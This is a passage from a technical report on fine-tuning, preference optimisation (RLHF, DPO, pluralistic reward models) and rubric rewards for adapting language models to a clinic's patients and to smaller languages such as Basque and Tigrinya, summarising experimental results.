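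Whether LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning depends on the training data. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two methods 72 times on example answers. Full fine-tuning had the same or a lower validation loss every time, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. LoRA needed a learning rate about 33 times higher, so a clinic that switches methods and keeps its old settings could easily conclude that LoRA doesn't work. LoRA does worse on raw text. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites an experiment by Biderman and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, in which raising the rank to 256 let LoRA match full fine-tuning for instruction tuning but not for continual pre-training. This fits the LoRA version's weak exam score in the Basque experiment. The clinic could reasonably use full training on Tigrinya text, if it can afford it, and LoRA for the nurses' answers.

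### How far a thousand examples go

The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that a small set of examples should be enough, because the model already has the knowledge. *LIMA* tested this by training a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on its 1,000 examples and asking crowd workers to compare the model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same Llama model trained on 52,000 examples.

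In smaller experiments, the team varied the examples used to train a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade the answers. Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions gave clearly better answers than training on 2,000 how-to questions from wikiHow, though the two sites differ in more than variety. Removing the quality filter lowered the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples of the same sort made little difference. For the clinic, three hundred questions on different problems would probably help more than a thousand about fever.

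These tests measured how good the answers seemed to people or to ChatGPT, but didn't show whether the examples had taught the model anything. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested this more directly, using base models that scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of one of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so it must already have had most of the skill. The team also used a copy of the model saved before midtraining, so the mathematics and instruction data in that stage can't explain the result.

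But the choice of examples matters. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 mathematics problems or 1,000 questions that need several steps of reasoning. The task-specific examples gave far better results on their own tasks, so teaching a model a good general style doesn't bring out all its abilities. None of this helps if the model lacks the knowledge, as it may with local medicines or a new national treatment guide.

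### When the answers contain new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on mixtures of known and unknown facts. To sort the facts, they first asked the base model short factual questions, repeating each one many times with different sample questions in the prompt. A fact counted as unknown if the model never answered its question correctly.

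The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on test questions was 37.5% if training stopped at the best point and 25.8% if it continued until the model had learned the training set. Stopping early avoids much of the loss in accuracy, but only because the model hasn't yet learned the unknown facts.

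The effect also appears in newer models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it knew before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data held only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

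Their explanation is that new facts interfere with similar old ones. The team invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", while others had random codes. After a million invented places with realistic names, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points. With a million codes, it dropped by no more than 4. In their simplified model of memory, learning one new fact changes the score of an answer y to an old question by

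δ = η · (effect on answer y) · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and the last term measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two subjects are. Training the model on the statement that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents both as cities. If the same happens in medicine, training on a new drug would be particularly risky when its name resembles those of older drugs, though these studies did not test drug names.

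Kaplan and colleagues also found two ways to limit the damage. One is to train only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to each other. The model then learned the question format and kept its old facts, but learned almost none of the new ones. The other is self-distillation, which adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in training:

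L = L_task + λ · L_distill

With this penalty, the model learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points. LoRA didn't give the same protection at any rank tested. The two remedies also worked on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples from Alpaca, where standard training reduced factual accuracy by 7.4 points, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9. The original finding therefore holds less generally than it seemed to in 2024, at least for models of this size.

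In these experiments, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. Patients face a different problem when a model makes up an answer to a question it never knew how to answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) argue that example answers full of unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess. They split 3,468 example answers into separate claims. Another model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base model, Qwen3 4B, answered each question twice. The team then removed from the training answers any claim the base model couldn't recall fairly consistently.

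When the team asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people, 36.0% of the claims were correct after ordinary instruction tuning and 56.2% after training on the edited answers. But the second model refused to write about 252 of the 500 people, compared with 4 for the first, and produced only half as many correct claims in total, so most of the gain in accuracy came from making fewer claims. That may well be a good trade-off in a clinic, where a patient can take an unanswered question to a nurse.

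Example answers can also fail to teach the facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model answered up to 80% of questions that resembled its training data, but none about newly introduced subjects with uncommon names. As with EntiGraph, better results require many versions of each fact. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own study material from source documents. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this material scored 66% on a set of factual questions, about four times the score with plain fine-tuning. It scored only 26% on questions about company finances.

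### Turning documents into instructions

The timing of the questions may also matter. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which mixing questions about some facts into pre-training helped a model recall other facts it had seen only as text. Adding the same kind of questions during instruction tuning didn't help. Several groups have therefore stopped training on raw text and instructions in separate stages.

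For *DACIP-RC*, Khasanova, Saini and colleagues (2025) at Dialpad, a business phone company, had GPT-4o mini read call transcripts and write 26 million tasks with answers. The tasks included finding the time of a meeting, summarising the call and explaining why a customer said no. After training on these examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score on the company's own tests rose from 18.1 to 29.1. Nearly all of the gain was in sorting calls into categories, where its score rose from 20.2 to 49.8. On writing tasks it rose only from 17.1 to 18.8.

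The team also trained a base model on the same data. It scored 18.5 when the loss covered all the text, including transcripts, and 27.6 when it covered only the answers. The average example had about 1,450 tokens of transcript and instructions and 107 of answer, so in the first case more than nine tenths of the loss came from predicting phone transcripts and instructions. However, the transcript was usually in the prompt, so the model mainly learned to use a document it was given. For the clinic, this would be good practice for using retrieved documents, but a weak way to make a model memorise a treatment guide.

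In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) try to protect instruction-tuned models from the damage that training on plain text can do, when the developer hasn't released the base model. IKnow turns each sentence of the text into a request and an answer, without help from another language model. The model may have to fill in a missing token or phrase, identify the sentence's subject, verb and object, or build a sentence from these three. With a leaflet, for example, it might have to fill in the last phrase of "Give the child plenty of fluids."

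The team trained two small models on the documents behind two sets of questions, news articles (RepliQA) and scientific papers (SciQAG), and then asked the questions without the documents. The scores measure overlap with reference answers:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B, news | Llama 3.2 3B, science | Qwen3 1.7B, news | Qwen3 1.7B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.71 | 39.52 | 28.73 | 37.54 |
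| Full, plain text | 0.2 | 39.41 | 28.8 | 37.10 |
| Full, missing token | 35.47 | 39.66 | 31.71 | 38.55 |
| Full, missing phrase | 35.58 | 40.11 | 30.42 | 37.94 |
| Full, relations | 36.83 | 40.00 | 29.4 | 38.30 |
| LoRA, plain text | 37.19 | 39.89 | 29.31 | 37.78 |
| LoRA, missing token | 28.13 | 39.24 | 31.86 | 38.56 |
| LoRA, missing phrase | 38.62 | 39.12 | 31.39 | 38.96 |
| LoRA, relations | 34.32 | 39.26 | 29.53 | 38.55 |

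Full training on plain news text cut Llama's score from 34.71 to 0.2, while training on the same text with LoRA raised it to 37.19. The collapse happened in only one of the four full plain-text runs, and the team ran each experiment once, so an unlucky learning rate might explain it. The instruction format beat plain text in 19 of 24 comparisons, and all five exceptions were Llama with LoRA. The format therefore seems most useful as protection against lower scores when training updates every weight. Most of the other differences are small, a point or two on models of at most 3 billion parameters.

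*Mix-CPT* starts from a base model and trains it on domain documents mixed with general instruction data, with the chat markers removed, so that the model learns facts and how to use them at the same time. To limit forgetting, Jiang and colleagues also use a form of self-distillation. At each position, they take the original model's scores for all possible next tokens and swap the highest score with the correct token's score. They then train the new model to match these scores, which corrects the top prediction while leaving the other scores mostly unchanged. They finish with a short round of instruction tuning and preference optimisation.

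On medical text, *Mix-CPT* did much better than training on the documents alone. Llama 3 8B initially scored 59.8 on questions about medical research (PubMedQA), compared with 56.7 after training on the documents alone and 63.4 after *Mix-CPT*. On judging whether two patients' questions mean the same thing, its score fell from 66.2 to 55.4 with the documents alone but rose to 79.2 with *Mix-CPT*. The second test needs little new medical knowledge, so the general instructions in the mixture may explain much of the improvement.

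The team's results on Wikipedia partly support that reading. A Llama chat model trained on the same instruction data but no extra Wikipedia text scored 33.7 on factual questions, and the *Mix-CPT* version scored 33.2. With Qwen2 7B, however, the extra text raised the score from 28.1 to 34.6. The clinic should train one version of its model on the instructions alone before attributing any improvement to its documents.

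## Preference optimisation on judgements from the target group

Preference optimisation is the clinic's most direct way to use its patients' opinions. The result depends heavily on whose choices between answers the developer collects and how training combines them.

### Turning choices into a reward

RLHF usually starts with an instruction-tuned model, which can already produce answers worth comparing. The developer samples several answers to each question. Sampling is partly random, so one answer to "My daughter has a fever" might ask the child's age while another lists ten causes of fever. A judge then picks the better answer. Ouyang and colleagues had a contractor rank up to nine answers to a question, which gave up to 36 pairs. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so their data rarely shows where a second person would have disagreed.

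Next, the developer trains the reward model, often a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs one number per answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links these numbers to the judges' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so a single reward can't be interpreted on its own.

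The reward model can then score answers that no person has read. For the last step, reinforcement learning on these scores, Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can change the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the question, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The penalty matters because the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those the judges compared. Without it, training can push the model towards strange answers that the reward model overrates, or towards one high-scoring reply for everything.

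### Skipping the reward model with DPO

RLHF requires several models at once and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to pursue the same goal with a simple loss on pairs of answers. They start from the exact solution to the problem above:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best possible model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

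r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, with y_w as the chosen answer and y_l as the rejected one:

L = −log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

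Suppose a patient preferred the reply that asks the child's age to the one that lists causes, and β is 0.1. Partway through training, the log probability of the preferred reply is 2 nats higher than in the starting model, which makes the reply about 7.4 times as likely. The log probability of the rejected reply is 3 nats lower, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the model gives the patient's choice a probability of σ(0.5), about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. At the start of training, the margin was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

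Each pair affects training in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the wrong order, here 0.38, so pairs that the model ranks badly count for more. In the DPO experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would also be 0.47 if the chosen reply's log-probability had stayed the same and the rejected reply's had fallen by 5 nats. DPO can therefore reduce the loss without making the chosen reply more likely, so the clinic should read samples of the model's answers as well as monitor the loss.

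DPO matched or outperformed PPO in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Developers still use it, for example in the Olmo 3 recipe. DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas RLHF keeps scoring new answers as the model changes. For a clinic with a few thousand comparisons and little computing power, DPO is probably the more practical choice.

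### Whose judgements the model learns

The contractors were only one influence on InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for judging, and most of the questions came from the company's early customers, a group that began with its employees' contacts. The researchers told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. The clinic should therefore have patients judge answers to their own questions, and check that its instructions don't favour a style that only the staff like.

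Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can predict the choices of people who didn't supply its training data. Its accuracy was 72.4% for contractors who had supplied the data and 69.6% for contractors who hadn't. The drop was small, but OpenAI had recruited both groups in much the same way.

The choices of people less like the original judges are harder to predict. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbots' answers, often on controversial topics. A general-purpose reward model predicted 58.6% of choices, averaged over seven countries including Chile, Israel and South Africa, compared with 50% for guessing. The topics were more contentious than OpenAI's, so nationality may explain only part of the gap.

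Adding some of the clinic's patients to a large pool of judges may not help much. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a single reward model trained on everyone's choices learns the average preference, weighted by each group's share of the data:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_u η(u) · P_u(A preferred to B)

Here η(u) is the share of judgements from group u. Suppose 10% of the judges belong to the target group and favour answer A over answer B 90% of the time, while the others favour A 30% of the time. The overall rate at which judges favour A is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on all the judgements scores B higher by 0.58, while one trained only on the target group's judgements scores A higher by 2.20.

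Reinforcement learning can turn this modest lead into near certainty. If A and B were equally likely in the starting model and β is 0.1, the exact solution makes B about 315 times as likely as A. The trained model would almost never give A, even though nine in ten of the target group's judgements favoured it. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the reward model has already learned the average correctly. In this example, the target group would have to supply more than a third of the judgements for A to score higher than B.

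Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a minimum for the error. The distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and those that would suit group u is at least

ε · (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D limits the size of the features the reward model uses. A small, distinctive group therefore has the largest guaranteed error. In an experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, most of the simulated judges wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

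*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that every way of combining conflicting preferences involves a choice of values. It cites Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining ranked votes can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, but concedes that the theorem's conditions don't strictly apply to RLHF. The practical problem doesn't depend on the theorem, since a person in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them badly in all three respects.

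The clinic can avoid most of this by training only on its own patients' judgements. But it may collect just a few hundred, and its patients will disagree with one another too.

### Ways to keep a small group's preferences

One remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, Chakraborty and colleagues alternate between guessing each judge's group and refitting the groups' reward models. They then train one language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

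maximise min_u { E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

This suits a developer who must serve everyone with one model. The clinic could use its patients' reward model directly if it has enough data to train one.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. With the worst-off-group method, the minority did about as well as the majority only once it supplied about 20% of the data. Their theory suggests that the error in a group's reward model is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judgements from that group, so halving the error takes about four times as many judgements.

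Their alternative lets a small group borrow from everyone else:

r_u(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), B · w_u⟩

Here φ is the language model's internal representation of the question and answer. The matrix B picks out a few general traits, which might include clarity or politeness, and w_u contains the weight that group u gives to each. All the judges' choices help to estimate B, so the small group's choices are needed mainly to estimate w_u. This method raised the win rate by up to 20% over fully separate reward models. *PAFO* (2026) describes a simpler method, which trains a reward model on everyone's choices and then continues training it on the minority's.

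All these methods need sensibly defined groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that people's preferences change, that group membership can be unclear, and that small groups have little data while large ones hide differences among their members. Tigrinya speakers, for example, include both a grandmother in a village and a student in Stockholm, who may well want different explanations of diabetes.

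Group-conditioned methods give a single model information about the group along with each question. In the pooling example, the reward model could then learn 90% for the target group and 30% for the others instead of 36% for everyone. Oh and colleagues describe several versions. Group Preference Optimization gives a language model an extra module that predicts a group's preferences, but it is awkward to combine with RLHF or DPO. PAL represents each user as a mixture of typical preference patterns, so it needs only a few choices to place a new user. The evidence for PAL and similar methods comes largely from artificial or image-preference tests, which give little indication of how well these methods would represent a real community.

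Reweighting makes some judgements count for more than others. To reach an even split in the pooling example, each of the target group's judgements would have to count 4.5 times as much. Any mistakes in them would also be weighted 4.5 times as heavily, which is a serious problem when the group has given only a few hundred judgements.

Oh and colleagues use a different form of reweighting, within one country's data. They first drop the pairs on which the country's judges agree with a general reward model, since these teach it little that is new. They then reduce the weight of the remaining pairs according to how strongly the general model disagrees:

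weight = min(exp((r_chosen − r_rejected) / c), 1)

The rewards come from the general model, and c is a constant. If c is 1, a pair counts for 0.37 when the rejected answer's reward is 1 higher than the chosen answer's, and for 0.05 when it is 3 higher. The results below are averages over the seven countries and use a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

| Training of the reward model | All local choices predicted | Choices that differ from the general model's |
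|---|---|---|
| General model, no local training | 58.6% | not reported |
| All local pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only pairs that differ | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| All local pairs, weighted | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Mostly differing pairs, weighted and tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Ordinary training on local data gave most of the improvement, and the best variant added only 1.3 points. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 51.6% to 60.9% in Mexico but lowered it from 64.1% to 61.8% in South Africa. Overall, training only on disagreements did worse than guessing, probably because the model lost the preferences each country shared with everyone else.

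Even the best variant predicted fewer than three in ten of the choices on which a country's judges differed from the general model. Oh and colleagues don't consider a higher figure necessarily better, because strong disagreement may come from careless judging or a preference for harmful answers. But such disagreement may also be the reason for adapting the model. If a general reward model scores advice to take a tablet with breakfast far above the alternative, this weighting would reduce the influence of patients who rejected the advice because they were fasting.

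The starting model can also make it harder to adapt to a small group. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that instruction tuning tends to favour majority behaviour, and that the KL penalty then pulls the model back towards that behaviour during training. It therefore uses separate starting models for the majority and the minority when calculating the penalty.

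### What people approve of and what helps them

A patient might prefer a reply that promises an antibiotic to one that explains why it wouldn't work. A reward model trained on that preference would encourage the wrong advice, even though the judgement came from the target group. The best-documented example of this problem is LearnLM, Google's adaptation of its Gemini models for students, who may prefer to be given the answer rather than work it out.

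In *LearnLM* (2024), Google's team started each training conversation with instructions for the tutor, such as not to give away the answer. Raters judged how well each reply followed those instructions, and the team trained a reward model on their judgements. Instruction tuning helped somewhat, but reinforcement learning helped considerably more, because the judgements captured subtle differences in how a tutor followed its instructions over a long conversation. To preserve the model's other abilities, the team mixed this data into Gemini's own post-training, which a clinic using a finished model can't do.

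Teaching experts then compared LearnLM with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on. Those who read the conversations preferred LearnLM by a modest margin, but those who had played the students showed no substantial preference. Some of the role-players who preferred another tutor praised it for giving them everything they asked for. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) reported the same split after Google had built LearnLM's training into Gemini 2.5 Pro. Educators playing students rated that model and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful, while experts reading the same conversations clearly preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. The students in both studies were adults playing a part, so the results are only indirect evidence of what children prefer.

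Expert approval of a model's tutoring doesn't show that students benefit from it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 students in five UK schools, where human tutors checked every message from LearnLM before sending it. They approved 76.4% of the messages with almost no changes. Tutors most often edited messages for pacing, because the model kept asking probing questions, a style experts had praised, after students had lost patience. Students who had LearnLM's help got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the trial doesn't rule out that LearnLM made no difference.

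The latest trial is larger and tests Guided Learning, the tutoring mode in Gemini. According to *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), 1,763 students in Sierra Leone took part, and teachers in half of the 48 classrooms used Guided Learning in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Their students' scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those of students in the other classrooms, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained more. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons, so the result measures the combined effect of teachers, computers and tutor and can't show how much preference training contributed. Google has since started to bring Guided Learning to Search and Classroom (Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*).

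Other tutors have had worse results. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, ran a trial with 2,379 students at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, and students participated much less in the course's online activities. A review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found that AI can make learning easier and more pleasant while reducing deeper thinking, and that tutors designed to withhold direct answers look more promising.

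The clinic could ask patients which reply is clearer and more respectful, and ask nurses which is medically sound. It would then need a rule for when patients and nurses disagree, such as never rewarding a reply that a nurse considers unsafe. The clinic could also call patients later to find out whether they took their medicine correctly, which neither set of judgements can show.

### Rewards that don't need a preference

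For some tasks, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it's right and 0 if it's wrong. This reward replaces the learned reward model, and reinforcement learning otherwise works as before. Mathematics problems with a known result, code with automatic tests and multiple-choice exams all allow this. In medicine, a program can check a dose calculated from a child's weight. In law, it can check whether a cited case exists, but not whether the argument is good. A developer can also combine such checks with human preferences.

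Chih, Duan and Hou (2025), in *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU*, built DPO pairs based on whether an answer stayed in Traditional Chinese, which is mostly checkable. Their small Llama model kept slipping into English or Simplified Chinese. For each request, they used a clean answer from a larger OpenAI model as the chosen one and a faulty answer from their own model as the rejected one. After continual pre-training, instruction tuning and DPO, the share of disallowed characters in the model's answers fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, and the share of completely clean answers rose from 10.4% to 30.3%. The test counted most punctuation as disallowed, which makes a perfect score unusually hard. These figures don't separate the effect of DPO from that of the earlier stages.

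A check like this also measures only the language or script of a response. A random string of Traditional Chinese characters would pass, and so would dangerous advice in flawless Tigrinya from a clinic's model.

Much of what matters in a reply to a patient can't be checked by a program, but experts can often list what a good reply should contain. Such a list is called a rubric. A second language model marks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the reply satisfies:

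reward = Σ w_i · s_i / Σ w_i

Here w_i is the weight of item i, and s_i is 1 if the reply satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. For a question about fever, a nurse might give 3 points for asking the child's age, 5 for naming the danger signs, 5 for giving no dose before knowing the child's weight, and 2 for using everyday words. A reply that satisfies every item except the one about the dose gets 10 out of 15, or 0.67. If the clinic considers that mistake unacceptable, it should set the reward to zero for any reply that makes it.

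Rubrics suit fields where experts broadly agree on what a good answer includes, such as medicine, law and teaching. They are less useful for matters of taste, where the clinic still needs its patients' choices. They also depend on the model doing the marking. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* had several models mark 2,000 written answers from schools in Ghana using the official marking schemes. The best two gave the right mark 84.1% of the time. Newer models are probably better, but a marking model that is weak in Tigrinya could reward bad replies, and reinforcement learning would then make them more common.

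### Answers the model never gives

RLHF can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. The exact solution in the DPO derivation multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer that starts out very unlikely can remain unlikely even if its reward is high. Suppose β is 0.1 and a good answer's reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative. If the starting model gives that answer 1% of the time, the solution raises this to 99.6%. If the starting probability is one in a billion, it rises only to about 0.002%.

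Sampling makes the problem worse. If one reply in ten is good, a judge who sees nine replies has a 61% chance of seeing at least one good one. If only one in a thousand is good, the chance is less than 1%. When the model writes broken Tigrinya, patients mostly have to choose the less bad of two bad replies, and the reward model never learns to recognise a fluent one. Collecting new comparisons from the improved model, as Ouyang and colleagues did to some extent, can gradually extend its range, but each round still depends on what the model can write at that point.

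With DPO, the developer can add good answers from elsewhere, as Chih and colleagues did. If the pairs didn't come from the model's own samples, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training it on the chosen answers. This first step is instruction tuning and has the same limits. The clinic should therefore start asking patients to compare replies once the model can write a good reply at least some of the time.

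## The methods compared for speakers of smaller languages

Most projects that adapt a model to a smaller language report on only one training recipe, so it's hard to tell which step improved the model. The best exception is a study of Basque, a language of northern Spain and south-western France with about a thousandth as much text on the web as English. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) varied the starting model, the Basque text and the example answers separately, then asked Basque speakers to judge the results.

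### Eighteen versions of one model

The team began with three forms of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's base model, Meta's instruction-tuned model, and a copy of the base model that they had already trained on Basque text. They trained these further on Basque text, English instructions, Basque instructions, or some combination of the three. Counting the starting models themselves, this gives 24 possible versions. The team excluded those that would have repeated earlier training, which left 18, including Meta's instruction-tuned model as released. When a version needed both text and instructions, the team trained it on them together in a single run.

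The Basque text came to 4.3 million documents, or about 3.5 billion tokens. No good collection of Basque instructions existed, so the team made one. They gave Meta's instruction-tuned model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a plausible request followed by an answer. They kept a million of these pairs and had the Basque-trained copy translate them. The translations were mostly good, though one request to translate a sentence into English became a request to translate it into Basque. Ready-made instructions from a stronger model might have worked better, but then the team couldn't have separated the effect of the recipe from that of the stronger model's knowledge.

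The team ran each version on 14 tests in Basque and on others in English and Spanish. For two weeks it also ran a public arena where any Basque speaker could type a prompt and compare two models' answers for content and quality of language. About 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons. Most had a university degree and spoke Basque very well, so the votes are weaker evidence of what learners or people with little schooling would prefer. Some people voted carelessly to win the prizes offered to active participants, and the team banned those it caught.

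The team turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use, and centred them on 1000. A 300-point lead means winning about 68% of comparisons under the formula printed in the paper, but 85% on the chess scale that the team wanted the ratings to resemble. The ratings below have 90% intervals of roughly 10 to 20 points either way.

| Starting model | Added training | Basque tests | Arena rating |
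|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | None | 51.8% | 722 |
| Instruction-tuned | Basque text | 62.7% | 942 |
| Instruction-tuned | Basque text, English instructions | 64.2% | 1038 |
| Instruction-tuned | Basque text, Basque instructions | 63.7% | 1050 |
| Instruction-tuned | Basque text, both sets of instructions | 64.2% | 1050 |
| Base | Basque text, both sets of instructions | 61.2% | 1025 |
| Base, already trained on Basque text | Both sets of instructions | 61.0% | 1008 |
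| Base, already trained on Basque text | Basque text again, both sets of instructions | 60.7% | 1022 |

### Text, examples and the starting model

Basque text made the biggest difference. Where a model had no other Basque data, adding the text raised its test average by up to 12 points and its arena rating by more than 300. Basque instructions could only partly replace the text. The instruction-tuned model reached an arena rating of 918 with Basque instructions alone, 132 points below the version that also had the text. Adding the same text again did little for the copy that had already trained on it.

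Adding the instructions to the Basque text raised people's rating of the model by about 100 points but its test average by only one or two. Sainz and colleagues think the instructions kept the model from losing its ability to answer requests while it was trained on plain text. A clinic that relied on multiple-choice tests could easily have concluded that the instructions weren't worth adding.

The language of the instructions made little difference as long as the model was also trained on Basque text. The clinic could therefore probably use English examples to maintain the model's general skills and save its nurses' time for questions that patients actually ask. However, the Basque instructions were machine translations of the English ones, so the experiment can't show what examples written by native speakers would have added.

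Starting from the instruction-tuned model worked better than starting from the base model. With Basque text and both sets of instructions, the instruction-tuned start led by 3 points on the tests and 25 in the arena, though the arena lead is small and the two intervals overlap slightly. With only Basque instructions, the arena lead grew to 65 points. A likely reason is that the model learned more from Meta's post-training than a base model could learn from a million self-generated examples.

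Training on Basque in a separate first stage gave no measurable gain. The base model that learned Basque and instruction-following together scored 61.2% on the tests, and the one that learned Basque first scored 61.0%. The usual order of training is therefore convenient but not necessary, at least with this model and this amount of text.

The best versions lost some ability in other languages, which matters because most Basque speakers also use Spanish. The instruction-tuned model's average score on the Spanish tests fell from 76.8% to 69.2% after training on Basque text alone, and to 73.0% when the training also included both sets of instructions.

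### Preferences translated from English

Sainz and colleagues stopped before preference optimisation, but a smaller Basque study that also used Llama 3.1 8B included it. In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) first trained the base model on 80% Basque and 20% English text. They then tuned it on 518,000 machine-translated instructions and finished with DPO on about 61,000 translated preference pairs. A native speaker marked the model's answers to the same 100 Basque requests after instruction tuning and again after DPO.

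| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| The same, with DPO in Basque | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| Base model with Basque instructions | 14% | 34% | 52% |
| Base model with Basque text and instructions | 23% | 41% | 36% |
| The same, with DPO in Basque | 30% | 37% | 33% |

Preference training seemed to help the model that was already proficient in Basque but did nothing for the one that wasn't. This fits a general limit of preference methods, which mostly improve how a model chooses among answers it can already write. The changes amount to seven answers in one case and four in the other, and only one person marked them, so they are suggestive at best. The preferences came from GPT-4's judgments of answers in English. They can make a model more accurate or complete, but they contain no information about what Basque speakers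 in particular want.

The size of the instruction set also mattered. The Basque-trained model answered 15% of requests correctly with 9,500 translated, human-written examples, and 23% with the much larger automatic set. Meta's model answered 91% of the same requests correctly in English.

### Harmful requests in Basque and English

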